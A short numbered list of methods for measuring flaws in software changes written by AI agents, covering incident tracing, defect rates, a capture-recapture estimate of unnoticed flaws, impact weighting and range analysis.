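1. Trace each incident, rollback and urgent fix to the change that caused it. Record whether an agent wrote the faulty lines and whether a person reviewed them.
2. Report both the number of flawed changes and their share of all changes released in the same period. The share shows whether quality is changing, while the number is closer to what users experience.
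3. Estimate the flaws that nobody has noticed by comparing two separate searches of the same code. Suppose an audit finds 40 flaws and users report 20, of which 8 are on both lists. Users found 8 of the audit's 40, or 20%. If the searches are independent, the 20 reported flaws are about 20% of the total, which is therefore around 100. Obvious flaws are easy to find both ways, so the true number is probably higher.
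4. Separate flaws by how many people they can affect. A wrong price at the checkout and a crash in an unused internal tool shouldn't count equally.
5. Calculate the total with the lowest and the highest plausible value for each input. If the answer changes mainly with the flaw rate of AI code, inspecting a random sample of that code will narrow the range more than a better count of how much of it AI wrote.
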